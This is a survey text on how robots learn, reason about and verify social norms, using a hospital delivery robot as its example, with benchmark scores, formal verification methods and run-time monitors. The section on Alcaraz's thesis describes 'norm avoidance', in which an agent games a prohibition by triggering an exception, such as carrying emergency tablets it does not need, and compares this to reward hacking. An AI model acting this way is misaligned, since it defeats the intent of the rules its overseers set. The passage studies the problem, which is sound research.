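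The newcomer has 200 steps to pursue its errands and form a belief about the norm, which it writes down in ordinary language. It then takes the test with that belief fixed. To succeed, it must complete both of its goals without a single violation. The scores below, in per cent, are for layouts it already knew:

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | Goals reached |
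|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 99.7 |
| Humans, best per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% overall, and agents trained by reinforcement learning alone scored at most 12.7%. Opus 5's score dropped only slightly on unfamiliar layouts, to 51.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The human figure is less informative than it looks because the table counts only the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 norms.

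The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly anything from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol at one point inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this rule through 173 unpunished moves by others that contradicted it, and dropped it only after it was penalised itself. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

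A hospital robot that learned this way might have to interrupt an examination before learning not to. Fine-tuning has not solved the problem so far. The best of four training methods raised a small model's score from 0% to 13.7% on norms it had not trained on, but did not make the model noticeably more responsive to what others did.

Learning norms is also easier in the benchmark than on a ward in one respect, because every violation brings an immediate and visible sanction. A nurse may only raise an eyebrow, or complain to a colleague the next day. The norm never changes during an episode, so the scores measure how well agents acquire a norm, not how well they would revise one.

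### Asking before acting

A robot can avoid some of these offences by asking first. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in ten places on the Penn State campus. There were two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each place, Pepper did the following:

1. It turned its head to film the room.
2. It compared the images with the kinds of room it knew, and either named one of them or declared the room unfamiliar.
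3. The experimenter typed in the correct label, and Pepper updated its model of that kind of room.
4. Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions were allowed there, choosing the actions at random.

Pepper recognised four of the five rooms of a familiar kind and correctly judged four of the five others to be new. Learning a place took about a minute, and the three questions took about ten seconds. Pepper stored the answers as intervals of belief and plausibility, in the format of Sarathy and colleagues:

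| Is it allowed to … | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| be quiet | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] |
| listen | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | – | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| watch | [0, 0] | – | [1, 1] | – | [1, 1] |
| walk | [1, 1] | – | – | [1, 1] | – |

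Most entries look certain, but only because Pepper asked so little. Ten places with at most three questions each allow 30 questions. The table has 24 answered entries, and six of them are intermediate values that required two answers, which makes exactly 30. Every entry of [0, 0] or [1, 1] must therefore rest on a single answer. In all six cases where Pepper asked about the same action twice, the answers differed. (The text contradicts one entry, since it says that Pepper never asked about watching in the library.)

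Pepper becomes certain after a single reply because of the interval's starting value. One "no" sets the interval to [0, 0] and one "yes" sets it to [1, 1], whereas an agent that began at [0, 1] would stay uncertain after one reply. On a ward, a single "no" from a nurse in a bad mood could make Pepper certain that it may not speak.

Ayub and Wagner based the typed answers on earlier studies of norms, so the experiment shows that a robot can collect answers by context but not how a community would respond. They did not use the answers to choose actions, leaving that for future work. Asking about the robot's own actions can reveal norms that people might well leave out of a survey. For example, Pepper learned that "Watch", which means recording images with its camera, is not allowed in a bathroom. A hospital robot could make better use of its three questions than Pepper did by asking about the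 actions it is about to perform.

### Correcting the robot's proposals

In 2020, Malle and colleagues proposed a way to combine prior knowledge with teaching. The robot begins with a Starting Norm Base, a set of norm records that researchers compile from surveys, nursing manuals and interviews. They do not expect it to be complete. People from the community then improve it in a Norm Learning Game:

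1. The teacher describes a situation in words. For example, the robot is at the front desk, and the supervising nurse asks it to take Ms Jones's medication to her room.
2. The robot looks up the norms for that context and proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The teacher corrects the proposal.
4. The robot changes its records, which over many rounds become a Refined Norm Base.

The robot can make at least three kinds of error, and each calls for a different correction:

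| Error | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | the robot overlooks that a doctor is in the room | the teacher names the context and perhaps the features that identify it |
| Missing norm | it collects pain medication without asking anyone | the teacher adds that the chief physician has to agree |
| Wrong demand strength | it enters through an open door without announcing itself | the teacher says that announcing itself matters more |

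The last correction often gives only a ranking. If the robot has stored +0.2 for announcing itself and +0.3 for efficiency, "announcing yourself matters more" means only that the first number should be above 0.3. A graded term such as "called for" would narrow down the value. That term had a mean of 7.31 on Malle's scale from 1 to 11, which a simple conversion turns into about +0.63.

The correction can also be ambiguous. A teacher who says "announce yourself first" may mean that the robot should announce itself earlier, that announcing matters more, or both. If the robot raised the demand strength after every such correction, it would overestimate the importance of actions that only need to come first.

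The game suits teaching prohibitions because the robot can propose a forbidden action without harming anyone. But in the text version, a teacher would approve "go to the far side of the bed" without seeing that the route crosses the drip line. Malle and colleagues were developing a virtual-reality version in which people watch a simulated robot move through the rooms. This should expose such errors.

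The first version of the game is simplified in other ways. The teacher supplies the starting context, the robot can perform only a few actions, and the teacher can give only a few fixed types of feedback. As of 2020, a full test was still to come.

Teachers will also disagree. The robot can compare their feedback and point out inconsistencies, but it still needs a way to combine what they say. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of evidence for inferring a population's norms from its members' statements, which accounts for people being ambiguous or unreliable. Its approach also screens norms with a moral reasoner before adopting them, because a prevailing norm may not be worth learning.

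### When a later instruction changes an earlier one

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes rules for working out what someone currently allows from everything they have said, since even one person can change their mind. The robot keeps each instruction with its time, context and behaviour. It also needs a default for cases nobody has mentioned. For private information, Olson and colleagues assume that whatever a person has not permitted is forbidden.

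Under this default, a permission holds unless a prohibition defeats it. That happens in two cases:

- The person stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything that the permission covers.
- The prohibition applies to the present case but covers only part of the permission. Here the order does not matter.

Four theorems follow from these rules:

| Instructions | Result |
|---|---|
| a prohibition, then a permission that falls within it | the permission becomes an exception |
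| a permission, then a prohibition that covers it | the prohibition cancels the permission |
| a broad permission and a narrower prohibition, in either order | the prohibition becomes an exception |
| a permission and a prohibition that partly overlap, in either order | the prohibition applies where they overlap |

Suppose the patient in room 12 says on Monday, "Don't tell anyone about my treatment." On Tuesday she says, "You may tell my daughter which tablets I take." On Wednesday the daughter asks the robot about the tablets.

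The permission applies, so the robot checks whether Monday's prohibition defeats it. The first case doesn't apply because the prohibition came earlier. The second doesn't apply because the prohibition covers the whole permission, since telling the daughter about the tablets always means telling someone about the treatment. The permission therefore stands as an exception, and the robot answers. If the daughter asks about test results, no permission applies and the robot declines.

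If the patient had given the two instructions in the opposite order, the prohibition would have cancelled the permission. That would protect her privacy, but it may not be what she meant. She may have said "don't tell anyone" because a curious neighbour had just left, without thinking of her daughter. It would be sensible for the robot to ask whether the earlier permission still holds.

The result can also depend on wording. Suppose she had said "don't tell visitors" on Monday. If the robot treats "visitor" as part of the forbidden behaviour, the two instructions only partly overlap, because the daughter might phone instead of visiting. The prohibition then takes precedence when the daughter visits, and the robot refuses to answer her although her mother gave permission the day before.

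Olson and colleagues make permission a precondition of a plan, so the planner carries it out only if it can prove that the action is allowed. They tested this with SocialBot, a chatbot that learns what people like and whom it may tell. It gave the correct reply in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict. The researchers wrote the correct replies themselves, so the result confirms that the program applies the rules as intended, but not that users would agree with those rules. In one dialogue, Plato forbids SocialBot to tell Socrates which drinks Plato likes, then allows it to share what he thinks of juice. The reply counted as correct is to refuse to answer Socrates, though many people would take the later sentence to permit an answer about juice.

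The tests involved one kind of action and one person's norms at a time. The planner also treats obligations as permissions. If the patient said, "You must tell my daughter when my tablets change", the robot would be allowed to tell her but would have no goal of doing so.

### Changing a behaviour tree in use

Learning affects a robot's behaviour only if the software that selects its actions uses what the robot has learned. In a behaviour tree, changes can range from a new number to a new arrangement of branches.

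The easiest revision is to change a parameter. If the night staff want the robot to speak more softly, a program can lower the volume limit on the blackboard, and the robot follows the new value from the next tick. A program can correct a demand strength in the same way if the nodes read it from norm records. Changing parameters is enough only for norms that the tree already takes into account.

A missing norm needs a new node, such as a guard against entering while a patient is eating. The robot can assemble the guard from a template if it can already recognise a meal and has something else to do, such as waiting by the door. A new exception needs even less. If the staff decide that the robot may enter during an examination with emergency medication, one more condition in the existing fallback is sufficient:

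```
Fallback: keep out of examinations
├─ Condition: no examination?
├─ Condition: called in by the doctor?
├─ Condition: carrying emergency medication?   [added]
└─ Action: wait by the door
```

This matches the theorem about a permission that falls within an earlier prohibition. If the staff later ban all entry during examinations, a designer has to delete both exceptions from the tree, which then contains no record of them. The approach of Olson and colleagues avoids such edits by storing the new ban alongside the old instructions and working out the current permissions when they are needed.

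Restructuring branches is riskier while the robot is working. Suppose the ward introduces wheel disinfection, and a program inserts "wheels disinfected?" and "disinfect wheels" near the left of the delivery sequence. If the robot is at the bedside, the new condition fails at the next tick, and the robot abandons the handover to clean its wheels. A sequence with memory that stores its place as a number can resume at the wrong step, because a new child on the left shifts the others. The program should make such changes when the robot is idle, for instance at its charger.

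*Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* calls all of these changes refinement, since they modify an existing tree without changing the rules by which trees work. It distinguishes refinement from generation, which builds a tree from a description or demonstration; extension, which adds new kinds of node or changes how nodes work; and evolution, which searches through many variants of an initial tree. Evolution would be a poor way to learn norms on a live ward, because the robot would have to try bad variants on patients.

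The assessment, which draws on 31 studies, a questionnaire and interviews with experts, concludes that the modularity and quick reactions of ordinary behaviour trees are not enough when a robot has to learn, reason under uncertainty or restructure its behaviour at run time. The enhanced versions solve parts of the problem, but none solves all of it. The studies concern adaptation in general, but norms add another difficulty, because the evidence for a change may be a single remark from one person. On the ward, it would be reasonable to let the robot adjust demand strengths gradually by itself and have a member of staff approve any new guard or branch.

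## Checking that a behaviour tree keeps its norms

A nurse who approves a new guard for the delivery tree cannot tell from the diagram whether the robot will respect it in every situation. A week of trials tests only the situations that arise that week. Formal verification aims to cover every situation. The designer translates the tree into a mathematical model and writes the norm as a formula. Software then either finds a run of the model that violates the formula or proves that none exists.

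### Three properties of the delivery tree

A prohibition requires that something never happen, while a prescription requires that something happen eventually, sometimes before a deadline. Here is one property of each kind for the hospital robot, written in the temporal logic that Kasenberg and Scheutz used for norms. G means "always", F means "eventually", and F[0,3] means "within three seconds".

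| Kind | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The robot never drives to the bedside during an examination, unless the doctor has called it in. | G((examination ∧ ¬called in) → ¬driving to bedside) |
| Eventually | If the robot is in the room without having knocked, it apologises sooner or later. | G((inside ∧ ¬knocked) → F apologised) |
| Deadline | The robot announces itself within three seconds of entering. | G(enters → F[0,3] announced) |

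The delivery tree can break all three properties. The first holds only if "wait by the door" keeps returning "running". Driving actions normally return "success" on arrival, and if a programmer writes this one the same way, the fallback succeeds as soon as the robot reaches its waiting place. The sequence then moves on, and the robot drives in during the examination. A decorator that turns "success" into "running" would fix this.

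The second property fails if the robot enters without knocking and an examination begins before it can apologise. The robot waits outside, knocks when the doctor has finished, and goes back in. The condition "knocked?" now succeeds, so the robot never apologises for the first entry. The third property fails if the robot has to apologise, because the apology comes before the announcement and may use up the three seconds.

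The first formula must also refer to the end of each tick, because no tree can react to an examination that begins between two ticks.

### Proving that something never happens

Tadiello and Troubitsyna (2022), in *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B*, translate a tree into a set of events, each of which has a guard and changes some variables. Every leaf gets one event for each result it can return, and the designer adds variables for the relevant part of the surroundings. To prove that a statement always holds, one shows that it is true at the start and that no event can make it false.

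Their example is a robot that starts ten metres from a wall and must never come closer than three metres. If it is at least five metres away, it moves one step closer. They assume the step takes effect instantly and cannot fail, and they leave out parallel nodes and decorators.

As printed in the paper, the event that moves a sequence on to its next child can never occur, because it requires that no unticked child remain but must also tick one. This is probably a misprint. If the model contained the same mistake, however, the robot would never move, and the proof would succeed only because a motionless robot breaks no prohibitions. A designer should therefore also check that the robot can still deliver the medication.

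### Checking every reachable state

*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) describes a tool that makes checks of this kind by default. The tool translates each node into a small automaton in Fiacre, a formal language for embedded systems. A model checker then works out every state that the automata can reach together and reports whether each node can succeed, fail or be halted by a parent. The designer can add formulas to check other properties.

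In this model, a condition may return success or failure at any tick, and an action may return any of the three statuses. The checker would therefore find the mistake with "wait by the door". It would also raise false alarms. For example, "knocked?" could succeed in the model even if the robot has never knocked. Designers can prevent some false alarms by declaring variables in the model to link the node that sets a value to the node that tests it.

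Ingrand's main example is a drone that surveys an area. Its tree has 38 nodes and about 49 million reachable states, which took an hour and a quarter to compute. The checker then confirmed, among other things, that the drone always tries to land after reading a critical battery level. The delivery tree has 32 nodes, but node count is a poor guide to how long a check would take, because, as Ingrand warns, a simple tree with many loops and parallel branches can be intractable, while a very large one may have few states.

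The same model can also run the robot. Calls to the robot's real code replace the arbitrary results in the leaves, and an engine that executes the automata replaces the ordinary behaviour-tree library. This guards against using a library whose nodes work differently from those in the proof, which is a real risk because two common kinds of sequence node share a name.

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that also combines checking with running code, but generates the code in Python or Haskell. It accepts formulas in computation tree logic, which can express that something remains possible, so a designer could check that the robot can reach the patient from every state.

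### Trees with thousands of nodes

In *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees* (2023), Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues tested a narrower kind of property on much larger trees. They looked for hidden constraints on order, such as that a node must not use a position estimate before another node has computed it. For each constraint, they used a planning program to search for a way to reach a state in which one node is running without the data it needs from the other. Any plan that reached such a state was a step-by-step example of the error.

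The method is fast because it first replaces every branch that contains neither of the relevant nodes with a single node that can succeed or fail. The researchers generated 2,400 random trees, one of them with 3,463 nodes, and nearly every test took less than a second. The method also found minor errors in trees from Magazino, a German maker of warehouse robots, although several hundred robots had been using those trees daily.

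"Knock before you enter" is a constraint of this form. In the tests on random trees, a node supplied its data as soon as it started running, so a knock that failed halfway would still count as a knock. The method also cannot express a requirement that the robot knock eventually or within a certain time.

### Adding clocks

Checking norms that have deadlines requires a model with clocks. *BT2Automata* (Matheu, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) translates behaviour trees into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and analyses them with the model checker Uppaal. The leaves of these trees are formulas with time limits instead of program code. A leaf such as "reach the bedside within 30 seconds" succeeds if the robot arrives in time and otherwise fails when the 30 seconds are up.

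Uppaal can search for a run that completes the task as well as for one that violates it, so the method can also produce a route. In one example, a robot has to visit two places and recharge in between if its battery is at 80% or less. The route for a robot with a full battery went straight to the second place, while the route for one starting at 75% included the charger.

Ingrand also proved that the drone tries to land within two time units of reading a critical battery level. These units are steps through the tree, so a designer who needs a limit in seconds has to know how long each step takes.

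| Method | The tree becomes | What it can check | Largest example | Rechecks earlier guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-B | events with guards | never | 4 nodes | yes |
| Planning | one planning problem per constraint | order | 3,463 nodes | no |
| Timed automata | automata with clocks | never and eventually, within time limits | 7 nodes | no |
| Fiacre | one automaton per node | never, eventually and deadlines | 172 million states (the tree of Nav2, a navigation package) | yes, for reactive nodes |

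The last column matters for prohibitions. In the planning method and the timed automata, every sequence has memory. If a designer applied either to the delivery tree, the model would differ from the actual robot, because the modelled robot would look for an examination once and then drive in regardless. Köckemann and colleagues allow new node types, so a designer could add a sequence that rechecks. With timed automata, the designer could write the guard into the leaf, as "reach the bedside, with no examination until then".

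### RoVer

These studies of behaviour trees checked distances, batteries and data, but no social norms. *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, 2018) presents RoVer, a tool that does check social norms, though it doesn't use behaviour trees. A designer assembles an interaction from ready-made blocks, such as greeting someone or handing over an object. Each block is a small state machine that includes the person's possible reactions. A model checker looks for norm violations in the background, and RoVer describes them in plain English.

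The worked example is a robot that delivers a package. It should greet the person first, say goodbye at the end, never talk while the person is talking, and not keep addressing someone who has not responded. The last norm draws on an earlier study of a hospital delivery robot, whose attempts to get attention seemed friendly on a unit where staff could easily be interrupted but disruptive on one where they could not.

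Fixing a violation of one norm can cause a violation of another. In the example, when the designer adds the missing goodbye, it runs at the same time as a block that waits for the person and prompts them to speak. The robot might now interrupt the person's answer, so the designer has to switch off the prompt.

Porfirio and colleagues evaluated RoVer with nine students who had some programming experience. Each designed an information robot for the entrance of a university building, looked for errors in the design, and then tried to fix them. Five received RoVer's feedback while looking for errors and four did not. The students with feedback judged the number of errors more accurately, with an average discrepancy of 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the others, adjusted for design size. They also found errors easier to locate and understand. But they were not significantly faster, and their final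 designs were not significantly better.

The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because the feedback listed the violations. The result for the final designs is hard to interpret because the researchers had switched the feedback off before the students made their corrections, and because nine people are too few to reveal a moderate difference.

RoVer also treats every possible combination of events alike, however unlikely, so it often reports violations that would hardly ever happen. Porfirio and colleagues planned to add probabilities so that RoVer could estimate the chance of a violation.

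### What a proof leaves open

A proof about the delivery tree concerns the result of the condition "no examination?", which can be wrong about whether an examination is taking place. Verification doesn't make such errors less likely. If ten deliveries a day coincide with an examination and the robot's perception misses one examination in twenty, the robot will break the norm about every other day, even if the proof is correct.

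The proof also assumes that each action does what its name describes. Ingrand proved a property named "fly not higher than 6m", but the checker confirmed only that a variable for the flight level never exceeds 3, which is also its declared maximum. The drone stays below six metres only if the code behind "go to waypoint" flies the drone to the height it receives. On the ward, "drive to the bedside" may have halted in the model while the real robot is still rolling or has stopped in the doorway because one action cancelled another's destination.

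Finally, the formula may not express the norm that people hold. One norm in RoVer's evaluation was that the robot should never greet the same person twice. That makes sense for a single conversation at an entrance, but on a ward it would forbid the robot from saying good morning to a patient on her second day.

These formulas also don't express how strong each norm's demand is. If a patient asks a question at night, the robot cannot both answer and be quiet, so a checker that requires both will report a violation whatever the tree does. The designer has to settle the conflict first, for example with the rule "be quiet, except when answering a patient", and then check the tree against that rule.

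A proof also applies only to the tree the designer checked. Ingrand notes that model checking cannot keep up with a tree that changes while it runs. If the ward staff add a guard, the designer has to repeat the check, perhaps while the robot is charging. A tree that reads norm records can avoid some of this rechecking. The designer proves once that the robot never enters while the record forbids it, and the staff can then change the record without invalidating the proof. However, the proof no longer covers what the record contains.

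### Monitoring the robot at work

A run-time monitor is a program that compares what the robot does with a formula while the robot is working. It doesn't have to explore millions of states, so it also suits trees that are too large to verify. Ingrand recommends monitors for such trees and adds them to the model as extra automata.

A monitor cannot replace a proof for every kind of norm. It can report that the robot is driving in during an examination, but by then the robot has already broken the norm. To prevent the violation, the monitor must be able to block the action before it starts. A monitor can report a missed deadline as soon as the time is up, but it can never report a violation of "the robot apologises sooner or later", because the robot might still apologise. To monitor that norm, the designer has to add a deadline, such as one minute.

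Monitors can, however, catch some errors that a proof misses. A monitor that reads the robot's measured position can detect that the robot is standing in the doorway while "wait by the door" reports no problem. The monitor needs its own source of information, because one that relies on the same camera software as the tree will miss the same examinations.

A monitor can also correct the robot, but if it can only halt actions, it may leave the robot blocking the door, as could a norm store that can only veto actions. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) addresses this risk. According to Ingrand's summary, its monitors correct unwanted behaviour when they detect it, and designers can verify the monitors and the tree together beforehand.

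For the hospital robot, it seems sensible to prove that the tree keeps the few prohibitions that allow no exceptions, such as the one against handing over tablets when the wristband does not match, and to monitor compliance with the rest. Neither method will detect an outdated norm, because both compare the robot's behaviour with the designer's formula. If patients come to dislike being woken by a knock at night, the robot will still pass every check, and the problem will go unnoticed until somebody complains.

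## Other control architectures that represent norms

A plain behaviour tree has no number for a norm's strength and no record of how many people follow it, and programmers have to copy its guards from branch to branch. Other control architectures store norms in different forms and apply them at different moments. Some handle these problems better than trees do, but they usually react more slowly or need more data.

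### Markov decision processes

A planner based on a Markov decision process searches for a policy, a rule that gives the best action in every state. The norms are encoded in the rewards or costs and take effect when the program computes the policy. In the simplest version, the hospital robot receives a reward for getting the tablets to the patient and a small penalty for every second it takes. Malle and colleagues objected in 2020 that such a robot is purely selfish, because only the results of its actions count.

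Malle and colleagues' main objection is that norms give value to actions apart from their outcomes. People prefer a robot that delivers information politely to one that delivers it bluntly, even if they end up with the same information. One could reply that the outcomes differ because the polite robot leaves people happier. Malle and colleagues answer that the planner would then have to represent people's feelings as well as the state of the world, and adjust its rewards to those feelings, which a robot that follows a norm of politeness doesn't need to do.

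The mathematics is less restrictive than this objection suggests, because in Malle and colleagues' own notation a reward depends on the action as well as on the states before and after it. A designer can therefore penalise the robot for bluntness even when nothing else differs. The objection does apply to designers who reward only the goal. A related objection seems stronger, which is that some planners apply norms by discarding every state that violates one, and this works only if the planner can predict the state an action will lead to. A robot that has "knock" stored as a norm can knock without knowing what will happen next, because it relies on the community's experience that knocking turns out acceptably.

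Malle and colleagues also object that norms can depend on history. In a Markov decision process, the current state must contain everything relevant to the decision, but norms favour what other people have done in the past. Adding past actions to the state quickly makes the problem too large. If the robot has 20 actions and the state includes the last ten it performed, there are about ten trillion possible histories.

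Most norms need far less memory than that. To decide whether it may enter, the robot needs to remember only whether it has knocked since it arrived, and storing that yes-or-no fact only doubles the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz's automata compress history in this way. Each further fact doubles the states again, so the objection limits how many norms a planner can handle at once but doesn't rule out the approach. Customs can be compressed too, since a single prevalence figure can summarise many observations.

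Malle and colleagues sketch a solution that gives each context its own small decision process, containing only that context's norm set, and arranges these processes in a hierarchy. The hospital robot might have one for the corridor, one for the doorway and one for the patient's room, with a higher process that plans the route through them. Norms that span two contexts would need special care. For example, a robot that doesn't knock while in the corridor breaks the norm by entering the room, so the doorway process has to pass on whether the robot knocked.

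### A learner with a conscience

Reinforcement learning needs no model of the ward, because the program finds its policy by trial and error. Norms are usually imposed as punishments during training, as with restraining bolts. After training, they are spread through the learned policy, where nobody can read or edit them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, keeps the norms outside the learner. The learner, like Pinocchio, does whatever brings a reward. A separate program acts as its conscience, Jiminy Cricket, and judges whether its actions comply with the norms.

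The thesis combines three earlier designs. In Jiminy, several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, put forward arguments about what the agent may do. AJAR turns a judgement about each action into a number and combines it with the reward for the task. Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning labels each state with facts, uses the labels to check whether the agent has violated a norm, and trains the agent to put compliance first.

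The advisers reason with formal argumentation, which represents reasons as points in a graph and draws an arrow wherever one reason defeats another. A ward might have this chain:

```
"Do not enter during an examination"
   ← defeated by: "the robot is carrying emergency medication"
        ← defeated by: "the doctor already has the same medication"
```

If only the first exception holds, the robot may enter. If the doctor already has the medication, this defeats the exception, and the prohibition applies again. Norms written this way are easy to inspect, but someone has to find all the reasons. Alcaraz therefore adds an algorithm that extracts arguments and the relations between them from data.

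Alcaraz tested the supervised learner in several versions of a simulated taxi environment, recording its rewards and violations during training. Alcaraz also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games a norm instead of complying with it. Suppose the hospital robot learns that emergency medication lets it into a room during an examination. It could then avoid ever violating the prohibition by putting a box of emergency tablets in its tray before every delivery, so that the prohibition never applied.

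Alcaraz compares this to reward hacking, in which a program earns rewards in a way its designer did not intend. The tests vary whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, and whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists. Some also include a second goal that leads the agent to trigger the exception anyway, which is the hardest case to judge. A robot that really has to bring emergency tablets to room 14 may pass room 12 on its way, with the same box in its tray as a robot that is exploiting the exception. A monitor that detects only the tray's contents and the door cannot distinguish the two robots.

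A hand-written behaviour tree is less prone to norm avoidance because it doesn't search for ways to increase a reward. The problem would return if a learner or planner chose the tree's goals, since the exception in the tree also depends on what is in the tray.

### Agents that adopt norms while running

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, designed a mechanism for agents that have to take on new norms at work, such as a robot lent to another ward. It sits on top of whatever program normally selects the agent's actions. The norms are a separate list, and the mechanism consults the list at every step. It blocks forbidden actions and can insert required ones that the agent's own program would not have chosen.

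Their example is a search-and-rescue robot that joins a team and has to tell the others that it has searched a room before it moves to the next. The norm is a formula in temporal logic, which the mechanism breaks down into rules about single steps. "At the door, knock before you enter" has the same form:

```
at the door ⇒ the robot has not just entered
at the door ⇒ "waiting" holds, or the robot has just knocked
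"waiting"   ⇒ next step: do not enter
"waiting"   ⇒ next step: "waiting" holds, or the robot knocks
```

"Waiting" is a marker that the translation adds to record that something still has to be done. When the robot's own program calls for driving in, the marker blocks the action. The mechanism can then insert "knock", which removes the marker and allows the robot to enter at the next step.

The formula applies again at every step the robot spends at the door. If the robot knocks and then waits for an answer, the marker returns, and the robot has to knock again before it enters. The designer can avoid this by writing "has just arrived at the door" as the condition.

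If every available action violates a norm, the 2013 mechanism stops the agent. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a robot in a care facility to explain why this is unsatisfactory. The family wants the robot to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the doctor wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. If both happen at once, the robot can avoid a forbidden action by stopping, but it then fails both the family and the doctor.

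They therefore define strong compliance, which requires every step of an endless run to satisfy the norms and does not allow the agent to abort. They prove that an agent complies strongly exactly when it never reaches a state where every way forward involves a conflict. A conflict can arise when a norm requires an impossible action, one norm requires what another forbids, or the norms require two actions at the same time.

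The most useful results for the ward concern sets of norms that are safe for any agent. A set that contains only prohibitions on the next action is safe, because the robot can always wait. A set of obligations is safe if each one applies only when its action is possible and no two can apply at once. A hospital could check these conditions before giving the robot a new norm. The care-facility norms fail this check because the family can arrive while the doctor is asking for help, so two obligations can apply at once.

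Strong compliance does not prevent very unhelpful behaviour. In the 2015 version, the mechanism may insert any compliant action when the agent's own program has none, and waiting is nearly always compliant. The rules also exclude requirements that something must "eventually" happen. A robot could therefore stand outside room 12 forever without breaking the norm about knocking, which concerns only the order of two actions.

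The mechanism also looks only one step ahead, which saves computation but can lead the robot into conflicts that a planner would have avoided. All norms in the list are equally strong, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues left the choice of which norm to violate to future work. Their evidence is mathematical proofs, which show what the mechanism guarantees but not whether people would find the robot's behaviour appropriate.

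### SONAR

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents select actions based on their beliefs about the world, their goals, and the plans they have committed to. Such agents can represent norms as rules that create or block goals and actions. Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad's SONAR architecture combines a BDI agent with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a distance of two metres might be "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2.

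SONAR has three kinds of rules:

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social interpretation | turns measurements into a social meaning | if the distance is low, the situation is very likely personal |
| Obligation or prohibition | creates or blocks a goal or an action | greet a person who is at a social distance and has not been greeted yet |
| Behaviour qualification | sets how the robot carries out an action | if the situation is personal, keep the voice low |

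Several small programs process the robot's camera images and speech. Another program collects their results every 0.2 seconds and passes them to the BDI agent as beliefs. The agent then works out which norms apply and selects its plans.

Behaviour qualification suits norms that are hard to express as the success or failure of a condition. "Speak softly at night" is a matter of degree, and a fuzzy rule can lower the voice gradually as the robot gets closer to a sleeping patient. But SONAR has no equivalent of demand strength, because the degrees measure how well a situation fits a word such as "close", not how strongly people demand the behaviour. The designers chose rules that do not conflict and ranked the robot's concerns in a fixed order, with greetings ahead of commands and commands ahead of posture. That order has the same limits as the left-to-right order of a behaviour tree.

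Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad tested SONAR on Nao, a small humanoid robot, with 25 adults at Delft University of Technology. Each person talked to the robot twice, once with SONAR's social rules and once with the rules switched off, so that the robot merely answered like a chatbot. They performed five tasks in each conversation. The success rate is the share of the 25 participants with whom the robot behaved as expected, and accuracy also counts reactions at the wrong moment against it:

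| Task for the robot | As expected | At the wrong moment | Missed | Success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet the person | 24 | 0 | 1 | 96% | 96% |
| Defer to someone in a captain's hat | 25 | 11 | 0 | 100% | 69% |
| Reassure someone who tells a secret | 18 | 9 | 2 | 72% | 68% |
| Notice interest in an object | 13 | 26 | 16 | 52% | 26% |
| Say goodbye | 16 | 3 | 9 | 64% | 57% |

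Most of these errors occurred because the robot failed to recognise the situation correctly. It deferred to people too early because it treated any visible captain's hat as a captain, even if the hat was still on the table. The success rate for secrets understates the robot's performance, because five people skipped that task. The robot responded properly to 18 of the 20 people who told a secret.

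The extra reasoning raised the average response time from 1.53 to 1.87 seconds. The standard deviation rose much more, from 0.61 to 3.29 seconds, so some answers took very long. Several participants left the room before the robot had said goodbye.

Participants rated the robot with social rules significantly higher on 21 of 65 questions, including whether its behaviour was appropriate and whether they enjoyed the conversation. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would account for about three such results. The article's abstract also reports greater trust, but the answers about trust itself did not differ significantly. Participants were, however, more willing to follow this robot's advice.

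The norms may not have caused these differences, because with its rules switched on, the robot also started conversations, asked questions, moved more and commented on objects. When participants described the difference in their own words, they most often said that the chatbot version was more passive. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same initiative and switch off only the obligations and prohibitions in one of them.

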